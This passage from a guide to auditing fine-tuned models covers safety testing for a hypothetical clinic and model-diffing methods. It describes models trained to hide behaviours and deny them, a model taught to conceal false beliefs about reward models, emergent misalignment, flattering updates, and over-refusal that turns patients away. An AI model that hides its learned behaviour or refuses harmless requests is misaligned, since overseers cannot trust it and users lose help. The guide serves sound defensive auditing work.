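2. Add 250 harmless requests that sound alarming, such as "How do I kill head lice?" Fraser and colleagues note that a model that refuses everything would get a perfect safety score. The public test XSTest contains 250 prompts of this kind.
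3. Run the base model and the adapted model on all of them, with the instructions and temperature that the clinic will use for drafting replies. Repeat this for adapted models trained with at least three seeds.
4. Set aside incoherent replies, including bare labels, and count them.
5. Have two judge models from different companies grade the rest. A nurse reads every reply on which they disagree and a random sample of the others, without knowing which model wrote them.

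Here are invented results for the harmful requests and for the harmless ones that sound alarming:

| | Base model | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent replies to 400 harmful requests | 398 | 352 | 361 | 340 |
| Harmful replies among them | 6 (1.5%) | 19 (5.4%) | 32 (8.9%) | 22 (6.5%) |
| Refusals of 250 harmless requests | 20 | 9 | 7 | 8 |

All three adapted models gave more harmful replies than the base, so the increase is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. Leaving out the incoherent replies doesn't explain it either, because even if all of them count as harmless, the rates for the adapted models are 4.8%, 8.0% and 5.5%. The adapted models also refused fewer harmless requests, which suggests that fine-tuning made them more compliant in general. If refusals of harmless requests had instead risen from 20 to 90, the clinic would have an overcautious model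 that turned patients away.

The clinic will deploy only one of these models, and only that model's score matters for patients. The spread between seeds shows that a retrained model could be noticeably worse even with the same data, so the test has to be part of every retraining. Even if a model gives no harmful replies to 400 requests, the rule of three allows a true rate of up to about 0.75% on requests of this kind. This result also does little to rule out kinds of harm that nobody put on the list. Methods that search for unknown changes between two models can help with those.

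Remedies for harmful behaviour need testing as much as the original model does. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested SafeLoRA, which corrects the LoRA weights after training to preserve safety. For Llama 1B on Science10k, the safest version cut harmful replies from 10.8% to 6.0% but lowered accuracy from 55% to 46%. For Qwen 8B on the same data, the most accurate SafeLoRA version was slightly less accurate than ordinary LoRA and gave more harmful replies (9.7% compared with 5.7%).

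Paramkusham mixed examples of preferred replies into the training data to keep the models refusing harmful requests. But in the two models that initially refused most requests, the share of harmful requests they failed to refuse rose by about 10 percentage points on average. Most of the added examples were helpful answers, so they probably taught the models to comply. A developer who tries this should use examples of refusals.

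A simpler option is for the clinic's engineer to apply the LoRA correction when the model sorts messages and switch it off when the model drafts replies. The drafts then come from the base model, which gave harmful replies to 1.5% of the requests. A nurse should still read each draft before it goes out.

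## Comparing the adapted model with its base

The hypothetical clinic's safety test covers only the kinds of harm someone anticipated. The engineer can also compare the adapted model with its base to look for changes nobody thought to test for. Researchers call this model diffing.

The *model diffing* page on the forum LessWrong traces the term to an article about the views of the researcher Chris Olah, who compared model diffing to the way programmers review software. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) explains the comparison. A programmer who has to approve an update to a million lines of code reads only the 50 lines that a "diff" program marks as changed.

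Fine-tuning doesn't leave 50 readable lines, and a list of changed weights would mean nothing to a nurse or an engineer. Most methods therefore compare something easier to interpret, and they differ in how much access they need to the two models:

| What the method compares | What it produces | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to the same prompts | Descriptions such as "gives shorter answers" | Text outputs |
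| Scores for every possible next token | A list of tokens that fine-tuning made more likely | Output scores |
| Average activations on the same text | Words and generated text that reflect the training subject | Activations |
| Activations broken down into concepts | Concepts that seem to exist in only one model | Activations, and much more computing power |

### Comparing replies

In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. A language model described how each pair of replies differed. A program grouped similar descriptions, and a language model summarised each group as a hypothesis, such as "model A uses more tables".

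A judge model then checked each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. Let $n_+$ be the number of prompts on which the behaviour was stronger in the model that the hypothesis named, and $n_-$ the number on which it was stronger in the other model. For $n$ prompts in total,

$$\text{frequency} = \frac{n_+ + n_-}{n}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{n_+}{n_+ + n_-}$$

A hypothesis that guesses at random has an accuracy of about 50%, however often the behaviour occurs.

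Kempf and colleagues tried this on a Qwen model whose fine-tuning on risky financial advice had caused emergent misalignment. One hypothesis, that the fine-tuned model gave unethical, dangerous or harmful advice, had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4% (17 of the 500 prompts). A developer who read 20 random pairs of replies would have had about an even chance of seeing no such case. The comparison also showed that the fine-tuned model's replies were much shorter, which the researchers confirmed by counting tokens (68 on average, down from 496).

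The same approach failed on a Gemma model that some of the same researchers had fine-tuned, in an earlier study, to assume that the user is a woman. It detected shorter, less detailed replies and more invented facts, all side effects of the fine-tuning, but not the assumption itself. Kempf and colleagues found that the model had never stated the assumption in its replies to these prompts, few of which gave it any reason to. A clinic with a similar worry would need prompts in which the assumption could affect the reply, such as messages about abdominal pain that don't mention the patient's sex.

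When researchers test hundreds of hypotheses about how two models differ, some will look right by chance. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) control for this in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*. They group the prompts by subject, and a language model proposes one difference per group from about 20 pairs of replies. A second language model scores how well new replies fit each description, without being told which model wrote them. They keep a hypothesis only if the scores distinguish the two models after a correction designed to keep false findings to about 5% of those reported.

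They tested this on a Llama model after editing ten facts in it, one of them about Tirana, the capital of Albania. The edited model often brought up politics involving Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union, even when the prompt was about an entertainer. It was also more likely to justify harm or deception. A standard test that measures only the model's preference for "yes" or "no" had shown almost no change.

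The method also found few differences where the model had changed little. Pope and colleagues compared another Llama model with a version that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. None of 135 hypotheses about personality and values passed the check. When the models had to complete factual sentences instead, about 10 of 50 hypotheses passed, most of them describing vaguer or less accurate completions. The findings therefore depend on the prompts. Each hypothesis cost about nine cents to produce and check, so 200 would cost the clinic roughly $18. Pope and colleagues warn that their method is based on typical replies and may miss rare failures.

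### Comparing token scores

A model's preferences can shift without changing what it writes. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, look for these shifts in the logits, or raw scores, of every possible next token. For a token $v$ and a text $x$, the difference is

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{FT}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{B}}(x)$$

where $\ell_{\text{FT}}$ is the fine-tuned model's score and $\ell_{\text{B}}$ is the base model's. Both models read the same ordinary text, such as web pages. At each position, a program picks the $K$ tokens whose scores rose most. If $S(x)$ is that set, the program counts how often each token was picked:

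$$s(v) = \sum_{x} \mathbb{1}[v \in S(x)]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The result is the set of tokens with the highest counts.

Suppose someone fine-tunes a model on documents about baking, and the vocabulary has only three tokens. These scores are invented:

| Text so far | Token | Base | Fine-tuned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
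| "The train leaves at" | noon | 8.0 | 8.2 | +0.2 |
| | Paris | 2.0 | 1.9 | −0.1 |
| | cake | −1.0 | 1.5 | +2.5 |
| "My sister lives in" | noon | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| | Paris | 7.0 | 7.3 | +0.3 |
| | cake | −2.0 | 0.2 | +2.2 |

With $K = 2$, the program picks "cake" and "noon" for the first text and "cake" and "Paris" for the second. "Cake" has a count of 2 and the others have 1 each, so "cake" is first in the list. Both models would still almost always write "noon" and "Paris". A developer reading replies would be unlikely to notice that the probability of "cake" in the first text rose from about 1 in 8,000 to about 1 in 800.

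Kocher and colleagues suggest using 1,000 texts, the first 30 positions of each, and $K = 100$. The two models must share a tokenizer. The method also needs scores for the whole vocabulary, so the 5 or 20 probabilities that some closed models return wouldn't be enough.

Kocher and colleagues also made the task harder by mixing the fine-tuning data with up to twice as much unrelated text. At every ratio, Diff Mining found more tokens related to the training subject than an older method that compares activations. An AI agent that saw the tokens was also better at working out what the model had learned.

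In a harder case, researchers had trained Llama 3.3 70B to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, such as that they favour recipes containing chocolate, and then to hide those beliefs. The list of tokens pointed to at least a third of the beliefs. It included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that one belief was about. But the researchers could match tokens to beliefs because they had a full list of the beliefs. Someone without it who saw "aluminum", "iron" and "calcium" would still have to guess that the belief was about adding atomic numbers to answers. The choice of text also mattered, as the tokens revealed a belief about colour words in Spanish replies only when the text was Spanish or multilingual.

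For the clinic's sorting model, the top tokens would probably be "urgent" and "not", which the engineer already expects. The list probably would not show that the model depends on "Sent from my phone", because that shortcut affects when the model answers "urgent", not which words it favours in general. Altering the inputs is a better test for it. Diff Mining would be more useful for a version trained to draft replies. If the name of a particular drug appeared near the top of that version's list, the engineer would have a good reason to reread the training letters.

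### Comparing activations

Activations can also carry traces of training that don't appear in a model's replies. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025) introduced the three-step method that Kocher and colleagues used for comparison.

1. Both models read the beginnings of 10,000 ordinary web texts. For each of the first five token positions $j$, a program subtracts the base model's activations in a middle layer from the fine-tuned model's and averages the result:

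$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{FT}}_j(x_n) - h^{\text{B}}_j(x_n)\right)$$

2. The program turns this average into words. It inserts $\bar{\delta}_j$ into the model while the model reads a prompt about repeating words, and records which tokens the model then predicts.
3. It adds an enlarged copy of $\bar{\delta}_j$ to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answers ordinary requests, and records what the model writes.

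One of the test models had acquired a preference for cats after training only on number sequences. The words decoded from its activations included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the program added the difference and prompted the model for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about "a cozy cat coffee".

The researchers gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also send both models five prompts. The agent identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 test models. The best agent without the activation results did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. On finer details, the agent with the results scored at least 4 out of 5 for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the best agent without them.

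The same researchers warn that these test models are unusually easy to interpret. Every training example concerned one subject, so a model could improve its predictions during training by always representing that subject, even on unrelated text. To check this, they replaced the fine-tuned models' activations along the direction of $\bar{\delta}$ with the base model's. The fine-tuned models got worse at predicting their own training data, and two of the three got better at predicting ordinary web text, as one would expect if the trace were a form of overfitting.

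Adding unrelated text to the training data greatly weakened the trace, even when there was only a tenth as much of it as fine-tuning data. When the amounts were equal, the agents no longer did better on average than naming the general subject. The broad training that turns a base model into a chatbot left little or no trace. Finding no trace is therefore weak evidence that nothing changed, particularly if the training data was varied.

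Methods that use a model's internals look less useful on harder test models. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it denied when asked. Their investigating agent did best with tools that used other language models to write varied prompts. Models that learned their behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than those that learned it from demonstrations.

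*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* also compares weights on the same 56 models. It subtracts the base weights from the fine-tuned weights and keeps only the strongest direction of change in each matrix. This worked much better than earlier methods on models trained on synthetic documents but hardly helped with those trained on example conversations. The clinic could try it with little computation, because with LoRA the difference between the weights is simply $BA$. But the clinic's messages and labels are demonstrations, so the weaker result is probably more relevant.

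### Crosscoders

The average difference gives one overall picture of what changed. A crosscoder tries to separate the changes into individual concepts. It is a small network that learns a shared dictionary for both models. Each entry $j$ has a strength $f_j(x)$ for a given text and two directions, one for each model. The crosscoder learns entries that let it rebuild both models' activations from only a few concepts at a time:

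$$h^{\text{B}}(x) \approx \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{B}}, \qquad h^{\text{FT}}(x) \approx \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{FT}}$$

(The full version adds a constant to each sum.) To see whether a concept belongs to one model or both, researchers compare the lengths of its two directions:

$$R_j = \frac{\|d_j^{\text{FT}}\|}{\|d_j^{\text{FT}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{B}}\|}$$

If a concept's direction has length 2 in both models, $R_j$ is 0.5 and the models share the concept. If the direction has length 2 in the fine-tuned model and 0.1 in the base model, $R_j$ is about 0.95 and the concept looks new.

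A concept that the crosscoder finds only in the fine-tuned model may not be new. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) describe two ways the original crosscoder can make this mistake. The first, which they call complete shrinkage, occurs because training penalises long directions to keep explanations short. A concept that is merely weaker in the base model can therefore end up with a base direction of zero. The second is latent decoupling, where the crosscoder's dictionary describes the same concept differently for each model. For instance, it might have one entry for "declines to give medical advice" in the fine-tuned model, but build that concept from separate entries for "declines" and "medical advice" in the base.

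In a comparison of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, most of the concepts that seemed to exist only in the chat version were affected by one of these errors. A different training rule, BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest entries in each batch of text and doesn't penalise length directly, largely solved the problem. The concepts that remained included recognising false information and several kinds of refusal.

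This remedy can leave other errors in place. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that fine-tuning can rotate a concept's direction, and that current methods can't distinguish a rotated concept from a new one. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a synthetic test with known concepts in which an apparent difference between shared and exclusive features appeared or disappeared depending on the number of concepts and the size of the dictionary. Some apparent differences between models may therefore come from how the crosscoder was trained.

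Crosscoders can also miss changes. Narrow fine-tuning has little effect on the model's activations for most text, so a crosscoder can reconstruct them almost as well without representing the change, and it uses its few active entries for concepts that both models share. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) reserves 80% of the dictionary for concepts that may differ and trains those entries to predict the difference between the two models' activations. It found a concept that controlled the trained behaviour in all ten narrowly fine-tuned test models. An earlier variant with a reserved shared section succeeded on six, and crosscoders that used BatchTopK alone succeeded on no more than five.

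Kassem and colleagues also compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a check that any diffing method should pass. Every $R_j$ in the reserved section was between 0.49 and 0.51, so the method didn't report a difference where none existed. Their claim of no false positives across the ten models is weaker than it sounds, because they used "false positive" to mean that a method failed to find the behaviour, which is normally called a miss.

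The amount of training data is a practical obstacle, since their training used about 200 million tokens and the clinic's whole fine-tuning run used about three million. Some of the same researchers had earlier published *Reviving Your MNEME* (Kassem, Farnadi and colleagues), whose framework also compares sparse features on general text. It predicted the side effects of fine-tuning and unlearning with up to 95% accuracy, and retraining on the texts that most strongly activated the changed features partly reversed those effects.

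### Comparing models with different designs

Anthropic's diff tool extends crosscoders to models with different architectures. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) divides the crosscoder's dictionary into three parts, one for concepts the two models share and one for each model's own concepts. An entry in one model's own part cannot help reconstruct the other model's activations, so training does not push it to represent a shared concept.

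In a comparison of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the tool found a concept in Qwen related to agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. When the researchers suppressed this concept, Qwen discussed the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it normally refuses to do. The tool found the concept in all five repetitions, and it found a concept for American exceptionalism in Llama in four of the five.

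In tests with known concepts, the new dictionary found more of the concepts that belonged to only one model, but it usually raised more false alarms. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this worthwhile in a safety audit, where a missed danger is worse than an unnecessary check. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how many people are available to do the checking. One comparison can flag thousands of features, and Anthropic says only a small fraction of them may correspond to real risks. A clinic with one engineer would find the $18 comparison of replies more useful.

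The tool could help a developer who is replacing one company's base model with another's. It doesn't show whether a difference between the models was deliberate or arose by accident from the training data.

### What a difference leaves open

Suppose the clinic compares drafts from the base model with drafts from the version trained to write replies. The adapted model's drafts are a third shorter and more often advise patients to wait a few days. Neither difference is necessarily a fault, since patients may prefer short replies and waiting may be the right advice for a cold. A nurse has to read the drafts to decide whether either change is a problem.

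A difference inside the model may also have no effect in use. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for confessing past mistakes that appears only in the fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned model might not use this feature, and the base might be able to confess mistakes even though the feature seems absent from it. Suppressing a feature and observing the replies is a better test, though the replies may change little. In Llama, suppressing the American exceptionalism feature had no notable effect, although amplifying it changed the replies a great deal. The clinic would also want to know how often the feature is active on real patient messages.

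The most serious limitation of comparing the two models is that it cannot detect flaws that pass unchanged from the base to the adapted model. The clinic's adapted model mislabelled 60 of the 1,000 held-out messages, and the base mislabelled 30 of those 60. Comparing their labels would therefore miss half of the adapted model's errors. It would also miss most of the adapted model's sensitivity to patients' names, since nine of the 12 labels that changed when the name changed also changed in the base.

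Comparing the adapted model with an unrelated one could expose some of these inherited flaws, but not those that both models have. An inherited flaw can also look new if fine-tuning brings out a latent bias, and the engineer may then wrongly attribute it to the clinic's data.

### When the base model changes

Developers also need to compare models when a provider updates the base. Kempf and colleagues compared the stable version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a preview from September 2025, using only the text of the replies, and found changes that Google had not documented. The preview was less conversational and used more tables and mathematical notation. A direct count confirmed that the share of replies with a table rose from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with LaTeX formulas from 5.2% to 11.1%.

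More tables may suit someone who reads the replies on a screen, but if a developer's software expects a plain sentence, they could break it in about one reply in seven. The excessive flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 was a more worrying change. Anthropic suggests that its own tool might have caught it before release, but nobody has tested that.

Google gave the preview its own name, so developers could choose when to switch. Developers don't always have that choice, because some providers change a model's weights, safety rules or servers while keeping the same address, as *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes. To find such changes, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of which affected open-weight models. Such changes can therefore affect developers who rent an open-weight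 model from a host as well as those who use closed models.

*Test Before You Deploy* proposes that developers treat an update like any other change to software they depend on, and block it until it passes fixed tests. A simple measure to begin with is the one in *RADE* (2026), the share of requests for which the outcome changes between versions:

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr_{x}\left[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\right]$$

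Here $g_t(x)$ is the outcome that version $t$ gives for request $x$. This resembles the flip rate, except that the input stays the same and the model changes. A high value isn't necessarily bad, since the new version may be correcting old mistakes. The measure misses changes in a reply's wording if the type of outcome stays the same. *RADE* recommends testing every update on a fixed set of requests and on a fresh set that differs from it.

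Suppose the publisher of the clinic's base model releases a new version. The engineer can't just attach the old LoRA correction, because it was trained for the old weights, so they fine-tune the new base on the same messages. The old adapted model got 940 of the 1,000 held-out messages right, and the new one gets 943. But the two models label 71 messages differently. The new model corrects 37 old errors and makes 34 new ones, five of them on urgent messages that the old model caught.

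Retraining the old base with a different random seed changes 45 labels, so many of the label changes between the two models may have little to do with the new base. The five missed messages still need a nurse's attention. Besides running the usual altered-input and safety tests, the engineer should compare the two models' draft replies, since 1,000 labels can't show a change in how the model answers a frightened patient. The clinic has the old weights on its own machines, so it can keep using them until the new model passes.
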